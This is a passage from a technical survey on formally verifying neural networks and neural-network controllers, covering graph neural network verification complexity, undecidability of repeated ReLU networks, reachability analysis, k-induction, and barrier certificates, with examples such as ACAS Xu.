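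The proof also implies a bound on the number of nodes. Chernobrovkin and colleagues assume that numbers saturate, so a count that reaches the largest number in the format stays there. We therefore need to keep at most about 2ⁿ nodes for each set in the formula, and can delete nodes that aren't needed for any set. There are exponentially many sets, so if a counterexample exists, one exists with at most exponentially many nodes.

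This argument replaces repeated addition with multiplication and assumes the network adds values in a fixed order. Chernobrovkin and colleagues note that the replacement is valid for some fixed-point formats but not for floating-point arithmetic, so the theorem does not directly cover every GNN that runs on real hardware.

The hardness proof uses tilings of a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid whose opposite edges are joined. Each position is a node that stores its coordinates in binary, and extra nodes mark the steps north and east. Going north and then east must lead to the same node as going east and then north. The network ensures this by using the readout to limit the number of position nodes to 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ. Since every pair of coordinates must occur, this limit means that no pair can occur twice. For n = 10, the graph has 1,048,576 position nodes and twice as many step nodes, or 3,145,728 nodes in total.

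### Limiting the number of nodes in advance

Chernobrovkin and colleagues also study verification with a limit N, written in unary, on the number of nodes. A counterexample is then a short witness, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether the property holds is coNP-complete. The limit is part of the property, as a context window is. A cutoff for a protocol comes with a proof that larger instances are safe too, but this limit comes with no such proof for larger graphs.

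Their prototype translates a GNN into a C program and passes it to ESBMC, a bounded model checker for software. They first tested it on a small network with three layers and three values per node.

| Nodes | Possible directed graphs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 s |
| 2 | 16 | 0.10 s |
| 3 | 512 | 0.85 s |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.6 s |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 10.4 s |
| 6 | 68,719,476,736 | 32.7 s |

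The time grows much more slowly than the number of graphs, so the model checker evidently does not check each graph separately. But for a trained network with one layer and two hidden values per node, verification took 17 seconds for graphs with one node and about 90 minutes for graphs with two. Each additional node adds unknown features, sums and ReLU cases to the solver's formula. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes.

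## Learned controllers: how many steps must be checked

A learned controller acts on a physical system repeatedly, so a counterexample is a run that starts in an allowed state and reaches a bad one. A size bound limits the number of steps in that run. No algorithm can compute such a bound for every controller, even when the system has only four state variables. Some restricted kinds of system do have a computable bound, and in tasks that end at a fixed time, the end time limits the number of steps.

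### The closed loop

Engineers call the physical system the plant. At each step, the network π reads the plant's state x and picks an action u = π(x), and the plant then moves to a new state f(x, u). If x_k is the state after k steps, the closed loop is

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k)).

Given a set of starting states and a set of bad states, the question is whether any run from a starting state ever reaches a bad one.

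Checking the network alone does not answer this. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that engineers usually cannot specify the right output of a network for every input, but can say what the whole system must avoid. Their example is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system. Its controller consists of 45 networks, which take up about 3 megabytes and replace more than 2 gigabytes of lookup tables. Once a second, the controller uses one of the networks to select one of five turn rates. A collision here means that another aircraft, the intruder, comes within 500 feet.

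The plant also moves between the controller's steps. If the two aircraft fly straight at each other at 700 and 600 feet per second, the gap closes by 1,300 feet in one second. The collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so the intruder could pass through it between two steps. Clavière and colleagues therefore check every instant, and they criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for checking only separate moments.

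In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) presented one of the first tools for verifying closed loops with neural controllers. Earlier tools could handle either networks or nonlinear plants, but not both. Verisig rewrites the network in the same form as the plant, using the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ) that the sigmoid satisfies, so that an existing tool for plants can analyse both together. They used it to prove that one network drives an underpowered car up a hill and that another steers a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles.

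### States that never repeat

Take a plant with one variable, x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, and the controller u = −0.3x. Each step then replaces x with 0.7x. Starting at 1, the run is

1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.343, 0.2401, …

No state ever repeats, so the recurrence diameter (the length of the longest path without a repeated state) is infinite. The ordinary diameter is infinite too, because reaching the state 0.7ᵏ from 1 takes k steps. Neither diameter gives a threshold for this system.

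The depth of the first violation depends on the property. If the bad states are those with x ≤ 0.01, the run first reaches one at step 13. If they are those with x ≤ 0.000001, it first reaches one at step 39. If they are those with x ≤ 0, there is no violation, but a search that checks the steps one by one runs forever.

A computer has only finitely many states, so in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the run above does eventually repeat. After roughly 290 steps, x reaches the smallest positive number in the format, and 0.7 times that number rounds back to the same number. But for realistic systems, the bound from counting states is too large to be useful. A pole balanced on a cart has four variables (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of turn). At 32 bits each, they allow 2¹²⁸ states, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A run through all of them would take about 10²² years at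 a billion steps per second. The bound also applies only to a simulation, because a real pole's angle is not rounded to 32 bits.

### One ReLU network applied repeatedly

If the controller is a ReLU network and the plant is linear, one step of the closed loop is itself a ReLU network N, and applying N k times to the initial state gives the state after k steps. Bournez and colleagues study repeated application of networks that map four numbers between 0 and 1 to four such numbers, with at most four neurons in each hidden layer. They ask whether some point in a starting region reaches a target region within T steps, where linear inequalities describe both regions. The difficulty of this problem depends on how T is specified.

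| Limit on the number of steps | Deciding whether a run reaches the target |
|---|---|
| T, written in unary | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

All three results apply even to a controller in the simplest possible plant, so complicated physics is not the cause. In that plant, the next state is the controller's output, x_{k+1} = u_k, and the controller is N itself.

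When the step limit T is written in unary, the problem is in NP by the same argument as for feedforward networks. We can unroll the T applications of N into one deep network and use its activation pattern as the witness. The same argument shows that the counterexample's starting state needs only polynomially many bits in T and the size of N. The search can still take a long time, because a run of 20 steps with 50 ReLUs per step has 1,000 ReLUs and up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ activation patterns.

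When the step limit is written in binary, even following a single run can take time exponential in the number of digits. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps in an hour, and this number has only 18 binary digits.

### Storing a tape in two numbers

The hardness proofs use a network that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a finite list of internal states and a head on an endless tape of 0s and 1s. In each step it reads the bit under the head, writes a bit, moves the head one cell left or right, and switches to another internal state.

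The network's four coordinates divide up the work as follows.

- x₁ holds the tape to the left of the head, starting with the nearest cell.
- x₂ holds the internal state, followed by the tape from the head onwards.
- x₃ is scratch space.
- x₄ records whether the input has turned out to be invalid.

This proof, like the one for verification with a tolerance, encodes the tape as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 bit and the digit 3 for each 1 bit. Binary would not work, since 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number and two different tapes would have the same encoding. A ReLU network also could not compute the first binary digit of a number x, because that digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions.

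In base 4, there is a gap between the two valid ranges (1/4 to 1/2 for a first digit of 1, and 3/4 to 1 for a first digit of 3), and the network's output can change gradually there. The function

lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4)

equals 1 for x up to 1/2 and 3 for x from 3/4 to 1, so it returns the first digit of any valid encoding. Then 4x − lead(x) removes that digit.

To see a step of the machine, leave out the internal state and look at only the first few digits. Let x₁ = 0.13 and x₂ = 0.313 in base 4, which are 7/16 and 55/64. The head reads the digit 3, a 1 bit. If the machine writes a 0 and moves right, the new values are

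x₂ = 4·(55/64) − 3 = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4,

x₁ = (7/16 + 1)/4 = 23/64, which is 0.113 in base 4.

The digit under the head has left x₂, and the newly written digit is at the front of x₁. For each combination of internal state and bit, the step is simple arithmetic of this kind. Valid encodings have gaps between them, so one continuous piecewise linear function can combine all the cases.

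The simulation has to be exact. Removing a digit multiplies x₁ or x₂ by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏε after k steps. A network that approximated the machine would need more precision, and so a larger size, for every additional step. The exact network has a fixed size and works for any number of steps.

### Flagging inputs that encode no tape

A verifier cannot restrict its search to valid encodings, because the starting region for a controller is typically a box, such as "the angle is between −5 and 5 degrees and the velocity between −1 and 1". Almost every point of a box has a 0 or a 2 among its base-4 digits and therefore encodes no tape. The simulation does not cover such points, and one of them might reach the target by accident. That would be a real violation, but we could infer nothing about the machine from it, so the translation would fail.

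A network cannot solve this by first converting every input to a valid encoding. Gaps separate the valid encodings from one another, so a continuous function that maps every point of a box to a valid encoding must map the whole box to the same one.

Bournez and colleagues instead check each digit just before the machine reads it. For z between 0 and 4, the function

err(z) = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(1/2 − |z − 5/2|)

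is zero exactly when z is between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. (Two ReLUs are enough to compute the absolute value.) Applied to z = 4x, it is zero exactly when x lies in one of the two valid ranges. At every step, the network replaces x₄ with the larger of x₄ and the new error, so x₄ can never decrease. The target region requires x₄ = 0.

For example, x₁ = 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Here 4x₁ = 1/2 and the error is 1/2, so x₄ rises to at least 1/2 and the run can never reach the target. By contrast, x₁ = 1/3 is 0.111… in base 4, which is a valid encoding of a tape of 0s, and it never raises x₄.

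The check may miss an invalid digit far along the tape because the machine never reaches it. This doesn't affect the result, since the run depends only on cells the machine has read. The box therefore contains a point that reaches the target if and only if the machine accepts some tape. Earlier simulations of Turing machines by networks of this kind were exact only on valid encodings, so they did not answer the question for boxes. Here both the starting region and the target can be boxes, as in most practical queries.

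### No computable limit on the number of steps

The undecidability proof uses only one starting state, the encoding of a machine with an empty tape. So even if we know the starting state exactly, no algorithm can decide for every network whether the run ever reaches the target. We can simulate the run, but if it hasn't reached the target after a billion steps, it might still do so later. Therefore, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the shortest violating run.

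Turing machines show how quickly these lengths grow. The longest run of any five-state, two-symbol machine that halts when started on an empty tape is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the longest such run has too many steps to write the number out in decimal.

There is a single fixed network of width 4 for which no algorithm can decide which starting points reach the target. This network simulates a universal Turing machine, which can simulate every other machine from a description on its tape.

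Allowing some error doesn't help either. Bournez and colleagues show that approximating the lowest output over all runs to within any error below 1/4 is NP-hard if the step limit is written in unary, NEXPTIME-hard if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit. Their result for smooth activations with a tolerance also covers repeated networks if the limit is in unary, but the binary case is open.

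The construction depends on repeatedly stretching small differences by a factor of 4. A loop that never moves two states further apart cannot do this. Bournez and colleagues believe such loops are easier to verify, but leave the question open. The question matters in practice because many controllers are supposed to bring the plant to rest, and so to bring different states closer together.

### Linear plants with linear controllers

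For a linear plant and a controller that multiplies the state by fixed numbers, the closed loop is x_{k+1} = M·x_k for some matrix M. The eigenvalues of M describe how the loop stretches and turns the state. The loop is stable, meaning that every run approaches zero, if all eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. For stable loops, Abate, Bessa and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants*, use the eigenvalues to derive a completeness threshold for the property that every coordinate always stays within given limits. The threshold is the number of steps the slowest-turning eigenvalue needs for a full turn, which is 2π divided by its angle per step, rounded up.

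Suppose each step of a loop with two variables turns the state by 30 degrees and shrinks it to 90% of its length. After 12 steps, the state has made a full turn and is about 0.28 times the starting state. From then on, the run is a smaller copy of its first 12 steps, so a violation after step 12 implies an earlier one.

A stable loop can still be unsafe. If both variables start between −0.5 and 0.5, the corner (0.5, 0.5) moves to about (0.16, 0.61) in one step and exceeds a limit of 0.6. A limit of 0.65 holds for this loop, and checking the four corners for 12 steps proves it. Checking the corners is enough because every starting point is a weighted average of them, and a linear loop preserves weighted averages. With n variables there are 2ⁿ corners.

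The full-turn rule is not reliable for every stable loop, however. Abate and colleagues' proof considers the part of the state that belongs to each eigenvalue separately, but the limits apply to the sum of these parts, which can grow for a long time. The loop

x′ = 0.99x + y, y′ = 0.98y

has eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98, so it is stable and involves no turning. Yet if x and y both start at 1, x climbs to about 25.7 at step 68 before it starts to fall.

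The smallest k ≥ 1 for which every run from the starting box is back inside the box after k steps is always a valid threshold. The part of a run after step k is then itself a run from a starting state, so removing the first k steps of a longer counterexample gives a shorter one. For a stable loop with zero in the interior of the starting box, such a k exists because all runs approach zero. An algorithm can find it by following the corners of the box. In the turning example k is 3, since three steps turn the box by a right angle and shrink it. In the loop above, with x and y between −1 and 1, k is 459.

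Abate and colleagues use their threshold in a tool that designs controllers. The tool proposes a controller, checks it up to the threshold, and uses any counterexample to improve the next proposal. It treats rounding in the controller as bounded noise. In tests on ten plants with one to four variables, it found controllers for eight, within an hour each. A second method, which covers all numbers of steps at once without going through them one by one, found controllers for nine, and together the two methods solved all ten. Abate and colleagues cite large thresholds as one reason for timeouts.

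These arguments do not apply to ReLU controllers. Checking only the corners fails for the network in the first section, whose output is 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 2 but 1 in the middle.

### Timetables and other max-plus systems

Max-plus linear systems describe events that have to wait for one another, such as trains that wait for connections. Each new event time is the maximum of several earlier times plus fixed delays. Mufid, Adzkiya and Abate (2019), in *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions*, use a small railway network as an example. If x₁ and x₂ are the latest departure times at two stations, the next ones are

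x₁′ = max(x₁ + 2, x₂ + 5), x₂′ = max(x₁ + 3, x₂ + 3).

Starting from (10, 0), the departure times are

(10, 0), (12, 13), (18, 16), (21, 21), (26, 24), (29, 29), …

The times keep increasing, so no state repeats. But from the third pair on, adding 8 to both times in a pair gives the pair two steps later. The gaps between departures at the first station are 2, then 6, and then alternate between 3 and 5 forever.

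The transient is the number of steps before the pattern begins, and the cyclicity is the length of the pattern. In this example both are 2. Mufid and colleagues consider temporal properties of the gaps, such as "from some point on, no gap exceeds 5 minutes". They prove that the transient plus the cyclicity is a completeness threshold for all of these properties, so checking four steps is enough here. The theorem requires every event to influence every other, directly or indirectly. Without this condition, their procedure may stop after 1,000 rounds without an answer.

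Max-plus systems are a special case of repeated ReLU networks, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The undecidability theorem does not apply to them because they cannot magnify differences. If no starting time changes by more than a minute, no later time does either, so the system cannot shift a number's low-order digits into the high-order places.

### Tasks that end after a fixed time

If a task always ends within a known time, dividing that time by the length of a control step gives a threshold that holds for any controller. An encounter in the ACAS Xu model starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet and ends when it leaves that range. Clavière and colleagues take 20 seconds as the upper limit on an encounter's length. With one step per second, the verifier has to cover only 20 steps.

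Such a limit is a threshold only if no run can last longer, and here 20 seconds is an estimate. Suppose the intruder enters the range from the side, on a course 9 degrees off the other aircraft's. If neither aircraft turns, the intruder stays in range for about 74 seconds, so a proof for 20 seconds would cover only the first part of the encounter. Covering every encounter in full requires either a longer horizon or a proof that the controller's turns always end the encounter within 20 seconds.

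### Exact checking, one step at a time

Without a threshold, verifiers can still check a chosen number of steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, performed this check exactly for three neural controllers with linear plant models and two state variables. Their method divides the plane of states once into polygons on which the network is linear, then reuses the division at every step. Each step maps a polygon to another polygon, so the states reachable after k steps form a collection of polygons.

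The method was compared with Reluplex, a solver for single ReLU networks. Reluplex must solve a new, larger query for each additional step and cannot reuse its earlier work. The table shows how many steps each method checked within an hour.

| Controller | Polygons | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (violation found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum controller is supposed to keep the pendulum upright. The method took about 30 minutes to find the violation at step 51, so a check of 50 steps would have found nothing wrong.

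Exact methods of this kind do not scale well to more variables. A single ACAS Xu network has between 30,000 and 40,000 linear pieces even on two-dimensional slices of its input space. Tools for larger systems are therefore inexact.

### How errors grow with the horizon

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) describes the usual approach. At each step, the tool computes a simple set, such as a box, that contains every state the loop can reach. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the property holds up to that step. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the set also contains states that the loop cannot reach. The next step starts from the enlarged set, so the errors accumulate.

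The loop x → 0.7x, in which the controller adds the action u = −0.3x to the state x, shows how inaccurate this can be. If x starts between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.3 and 0.3. A tool that keeps only these two ranges must include the case x = 1, u = 0.3, although the controller never picks that action at x = 1. It therefore computes a range of −1.3 to 1.3 for the next state. After ten steps the computed range is about −13.8 to 13.8, while the true range is about −0.028 to 0.028.

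Everett and colleagues avoid this by bounding the action with linear functions of the state, as CROWN does for single networks. If the bounds show that the action is always within 0.05 of −0.3x, a range of ±r becomes ±(0.7r + 0.05). Over many steps the range settles at about ±0.17, so the error stays small.

Loops that push states apart are much harder. If each step stretches distances by a factor L and adds an error e, the total error after k steps is up to

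e·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 1.2 and e = 0.001, this is about 0.03 after 10 steps but about 45 after 50.

The error per step also depends on the size of the set. If the input to a ReLU ranges from −r to r, the straight line that bounds it from above is up to r/2 too high. Suppose the range of true states shrinks from ±r to ±0.7r in each step, but these overestimates add 0.4r to the computed bound. The computed range then grows by 10% per step even though the loop is stable.

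The shape of the sets causes errors too. In the linear example above, each step turns the state by 30 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. A tilted square doesn't fit into an upright box of the same size, so if a tool encloses it in a new upright box at every step, the boxes grow by about 23% each time. After 12 steps, the box is about 12 times as wide as at the start, although the system has shrunk every state to 0.28 times its starting length.

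Splitting the starting set into smaller parts reduces all of these errors. Everett and colleagues combined splitting with their linear bounds and obtained results ten times tighter than an earlier method's in half the time. But halving a box along every axis gives 4 parts in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve.

### Neural controllers that tools could verify in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's tasks, which have since been used to test a new tool called CLIPPER.

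*Closing the Loop* (September 2026) introduces CLIPPER and tests it on 12 tasks across nine systems. In each task, the tool must determine whether the controller reaches a goal while avoiding bad states. A few of the properties are false, so for these the tool has to find a violation. The paper reports that CLIPPER solved two of the largest tasks, airplane (12 state variables) and attitude control (six). Of two established tools, CORA gave no conclusive answer on either task, and immrax solved both but took four to six times as long as CLIPPER. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on two other systems.

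These results are for plants that move in discrete steps. The tools approximated each differential equation by holding the rate of change constant during a step. A proof for the approximate plant covers the real one only if someone also bounds the difference between them.

Such tests still use short horizons. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) measures the speed and accuracy of its GPU-based tool over 10 steps, which a controller acting 50 times a second completes in 0.2 seconds.

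## Proving safety for all time without a bound on length

A proof that covers a fixed number of steps doesn't rule out a failure at a later step. An inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave, can prove safety for runs of every length. Every run starts in the set and stays there, so if the set contains no bad state, no run ever reaches one.

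### One step instead of many

A candidate invariant fails if one state in the set has a successor outside it. Checking the invariant therefore reduces a question about runs of any length to a question about one step, and a counterexample consists of only a state and its successor.

In the loop x → 0.7x, nonzero states never repeat. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 and the bad states are those with |x| ≥ 2. One check proves the loop safe for all time. The interval [−1, 1] is an invariant because if |x| ≤ 1, then |0.7x| ≤ 0.7, so the next state is still in the interval. If x instead starts at 1 and the bad states are those with x ≤ 0, the set of positive numbers is an invariant that proves safety.

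*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, points out that compounding errors limit step-by-step reachability tools to finite horizons. An inductive proof incurs the error of only one step, so inexact tools benefit from induction too. If a tool bounds the controller's action to within 0.05 of −0.3x, it computes a range of ±0.75 for the next state, which still fits inside [−1, 1].

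Suppose the controller is a ReLU network, the plant is linear, and the candidate invariant is a set described by linear inequalities, such as a box. The candidate fails if some state in the set has a successor that violates one of the inequalities. Checking each inequality takes one reachability query for a ReLU network, so a four-dimensional box needs eight queries. The activation pattern is again a short witness, and by the linear-programming argument for feedforward networks, the state needs only polynomially many bits. Each query has as many ReLUs as the controller, however long the runs are.

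### The shape of the set

Finding a suitable set can be hard even for simple loops. The earlier linear loop turns the state by 30 degrees and shrinks it to 90% of its length, with both variables starting between −0.5 and 0.5. No upright box is an invariant for this loop, because one step turns the box into a tilted one that doesn't fit inside the original. The width and height of the smallest upright box around the tilted one always add up to 23% more than those of the original.

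A disc works, because every step brings the state closer to the centre. The disc of radius 0.71 contains the starting square, so neither variable ever exceeds 0.71. But the disc contains the point (0, 0.7), so it cannot prove the tighter limit of 0.65, which also holds. We can prove that limit with the set made up of the starting square and its images after one and two steps. The image after three steps lies inside the starting square, so no step leaves this set.

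### Invariants for recurrent networks

The older way to verify a recurrent network over T steps is to unroll it into a feedforward network with T copies of the original. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) instead bounds the network's memory by a linear function of time.

In their example, a single memory value m starts at 0. At each step the network adds an input between −3 and 3 to m, applies a ReLU, then outputs the result and stores it as the new m. The property to prove is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The candidate invariant is that before step t, m is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at t = 1, and if it holds before step t, the new m is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds before step t + 1. The output at step 5 is therefore at most 15.

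The tool finds the slope by binary search. A slope of 2 is too small, because the first input can raise m to 3. A slope of 4 gives a valid invariant, but the invariant is too weak to prove the property because it allows an output of 19 at step 5. Each check uses a network only one neuron larger than the original.

On a small network, the method solved a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also tested six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, with 2,850 robustness queries over 2 to 20 steps. They proved 1,919 (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive because either the network was not robust or the linear bounds were too loose. These bounds grow with t, although the real values typically do not, so the method proved fewer properties over longer runs. It also covers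 only the chosen number of steps, because an invariant for all time needs a bound that does not grow.

### k-induction

Sometimes a property is true but is not itself an invariant. Suppose each step replaces (x, y) with (y, 0.5x), both variables start between −1 and 1, and the property is |x| ≤ 1. The state (0, 5) satisfies the property, but its successor (5, 0) does not, so the one-step check fails. However, no run reaches (0, 5), because y also stays between −1 and 1. These two states are a counterexample to induction but not a violation of the property, since a violation has to be reached from a starting state.

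One remedy is k-induction, which looks at k consecutive states instead of one. It has two parts:

1. No run violates the property in its first k states.
2. Whenever k consecutive states satisfy the property, the next state does too.

k-induction with k = 2 proves the property in the example. If (x, y) and its successor (y, 0.5x) both satisfy the property, then |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1. The third state, (0.5x, 0.5y), then also satisfies it, because |0.5x| ≤ 0.5. The first part also holds, because the first two states of any run have x and y as their first coordinates. Ordinary induction would also work if we added |y| ≤ 1 to the property, but with k-induction we don't have to guess this missing condition.

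k-induction cannot prove some true properties, however large k is. Suppose a loop multiplies x by 1.1, starts at exactly 0, and should keep |x| ≤ 1. The property holds because x stays at 0 forever. But for every k, some small unreachable value satisfies the property for k states and then grows past 1, so the induction step fails. The set containing only 0 is an invariant that proves the property directly.

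*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies k-induction to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded model checking, which searches for real violations, and k-induction, which searches for a proof. If neither succeeds, it increases k. The earlier version had only bounded model checking, so it could find violations but could prove properties only for very short runs.

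One controller was Aurora, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. Its network has 48 ReLUs and reads three statistics from each of the last ten steps. One property is that, if network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises the rate. A violation would be an infinite run under those conditions in which the rate never rises, so it is enough to show that, for some k, any k consecutive steps from any state include an increase. The tool proved this in a few seconds with k = 2. The matching property for poor conditions, that Aurora eventually lowers the rate, needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Consecutive inputs share the statistics from nine of their ten steps, which the tool uses to narrow the search.

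For Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, k = 1 was enough to prove a safety property that the earlier version could neither prove nor refute. The proof took about 20 minutes and assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

One can also define an invariant indirectly, as the set of states where some function B is at most 0. B is a barrier function if it is at most 0 on every starting state, positive on every bad state, and cannot become positive along a run. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses the condition that the next value of B is at most λ·B(x), where x is the current state and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If B(x) is not positive, neither is λ·B(x), so the next state is also in the set.

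For the turning loop, B = x² + y² − 0.5 describes the disc used above. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 0.81, so the condition holds with λ = 0.81.

A Lyapunov function proves that the state approaches a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every run. For the turning loop, x² + y² is a Lyapunov function. A decreasing function whose value can fall only finitely many times also proves that something eventually happens. For example, a bounded search must go 2ⁿ − 1 steps deep to show that the n-bit counter reaches its final value. But a one-step check can prove that the distance to that value falls by 1 at every step until it is zero, which is enough to show that the counter gets there.

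### Networks as certificates

A barrier or Lyapunov function can be a trained network. The network learns to satisfy the conditions on sampled states, and a solver then checks them on all states. If the solver finds a state where a condition fails, that state is added to the training data and the process repeats. The proof depends only on the final check, so the training does not need to be reliable.

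Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) applied this method to digital circuits in *Neural Model Checking*. As in the proof of completeness thresholds, they combine the circuit with a Büchi automaton that accepts violations. They train a network whose output must never rise and must fall whenever the automaton leaves an accepting state. Accepting states can then occur only finitely often, so no violation exists. On 194 verification tasks with time limits below five hours, the method completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic tool ABC, 34% more than nuXmv, and 11% more than the leading commercial tool.

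If the barrier function is a ReLU network and the plant moves in continuous time, the boundary of the invariant set consists of flat pieces. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that no run can leave the set if and only if the plant's direction of motion never points outwards across any of these pieces. Earlier practical methods used conditions that were sufficient but not necessary, so a valid certificate could fail the check. The new condition can also show that a certificate is wrong, but the system may still be safe, since another certificate might work.

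Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine barrier functions with k-induction in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*. The function may rise by up to ε in one step, but after k steps it must be no higher than it was. Bad states must have values above (k − 1)ε, so the system cannot reach them during a temporary rise. In one experiment with two state variables, they trained a network with four hidden neurons for k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The solver found a counterexample to the first network, but verified the second after retraining with 20 points near that counterexample. The verified function fails the ordinary conditions, where k = 1.

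Researchers have compared several of these methods on a spacecraft docking problem. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) simulated 4,000 random runs for each network design. Small networks could learn to dock, but even large ones were not reliably safe, and docking took at least 50 steps on average. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that k-induction could prove that the spacecraft eventually docks if the training was designed to make verification easier. Certificates combining Lyapunov and barrier conditions could prove both docking and safety, while step-by-step reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee.

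### Dividing the states into cells

Another approach replaces the infinite set of states with a finite graph of cells. The graph has an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first has a successor in the second. Every real run follows a path through the graph, so if no path violates the property, no run does. Because the graph is finite, the completeness thresholds for finite-state systems apply again.

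Grouping states into cells can cause false alarms, because a path may combine steps that start from different states in the same cell. Suppose x starts between 0 and 1, each step multiplies it by 0.7, and the property is that x eventually falls to 0.5 or below. With the cells [0, 0.5] and (0.5, 1], the second cell has an arrow to itself, since 0.8 leads to 0.56. A path can therefore stay in this cell forever, although no real run does. Splitting the cell at 0.7 removes the false alarm. States above 0.7 lead to 0.7 or below, and states in the cell (0.5, 0.7] lead to 0.49 or below, so every run reaches the target within two steps.

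As with a grid of inputs, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ignoring some variables can avoid this growth. For DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to machines, Amir and colleagues let the network's inputs for resource use take any values. For a queue of identical jobs, they proved within seconds that the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even when no resources are free. This abstraction can also cause false alarms, because it allows combinations of inputs that never occur.

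*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) finds the largest set of states in which some choice of control actions can keep the system. It divides the possible actions into groups in which every action gives the same result when checked, so it only has to test one action per group.

Monotone systems need far fewer checks. In these systems, raising any variable never lowers any variable at the next step, as in some models of road traffic. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, train a barrier function that is also monotone, so if any state in a cell belongs to the invariant, the cell's lowest corner does too. The highest corner has the highest successor. A cell therefore passes if its lowest corner is outside the invariant or its highest corner's successor is inside it, and these two corners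 are enough in any number of dimensions. For x → 0.7x and the invariant x ≤ 1, the cell from 0.9 to 1.1 passes because 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77. The cell from 0.9 to 1.5 fails because 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, but this is a false alarm, which dividing the cell more finely removes.

This method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulator queries, and a traffic network with 1,000 variables in 542 seconds, using 151,001 queries. Of the two methods tested for comparison, one did not finish either task within 12 hours and the other ran out of memory. The results depend on the system being monotone and on bad states staying bad when a variable increases, as when roads get too full. Other systems can be embedded in larger monotone ones, but the benchmarks do not show how well the method would then work.

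### Unlimited-time proofs for aircraft collision avoidance

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, analyze the physical system separately from the network. They use differential dynamic logic, which is a logic for proving properties of programs that interact with differential equations. With it, they prove that a control envelope, a rule that permits certain actions in each state, keeps the system safe forever. The proof includes an invariant and covers every instant between control steps. They then need to check only once whether the network picks a forbidden action in any state in the invariant. If it doesn't, the safety proof also applies to the network, for unlimited time.

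Their running example is a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. In a simplified version of the envelope, the rear car can brake at 5 m/s² and chooses an action once a second. If it approaches the front car at v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to brake, so the invariant is that the gap is larger than v²/10 metres. At v = 10, it needs 10 metres. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, the gap shrinks by 11 metres and v rises to 12, which requires another 14.4 metres. The envelope therefore permits this action only if the gap is larger than 25.4 metres.

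Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot directly answer the query, which contains v². Teuber and colleagues approximate the nonlinear conditions with linear pieces, run a standard verifier, and check exactly whether any counterexamples it finds are real. They also organise the cases to avoid repeated work. For the aircraft networks, their method produced about 19,000 linear queries, whereas a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion.

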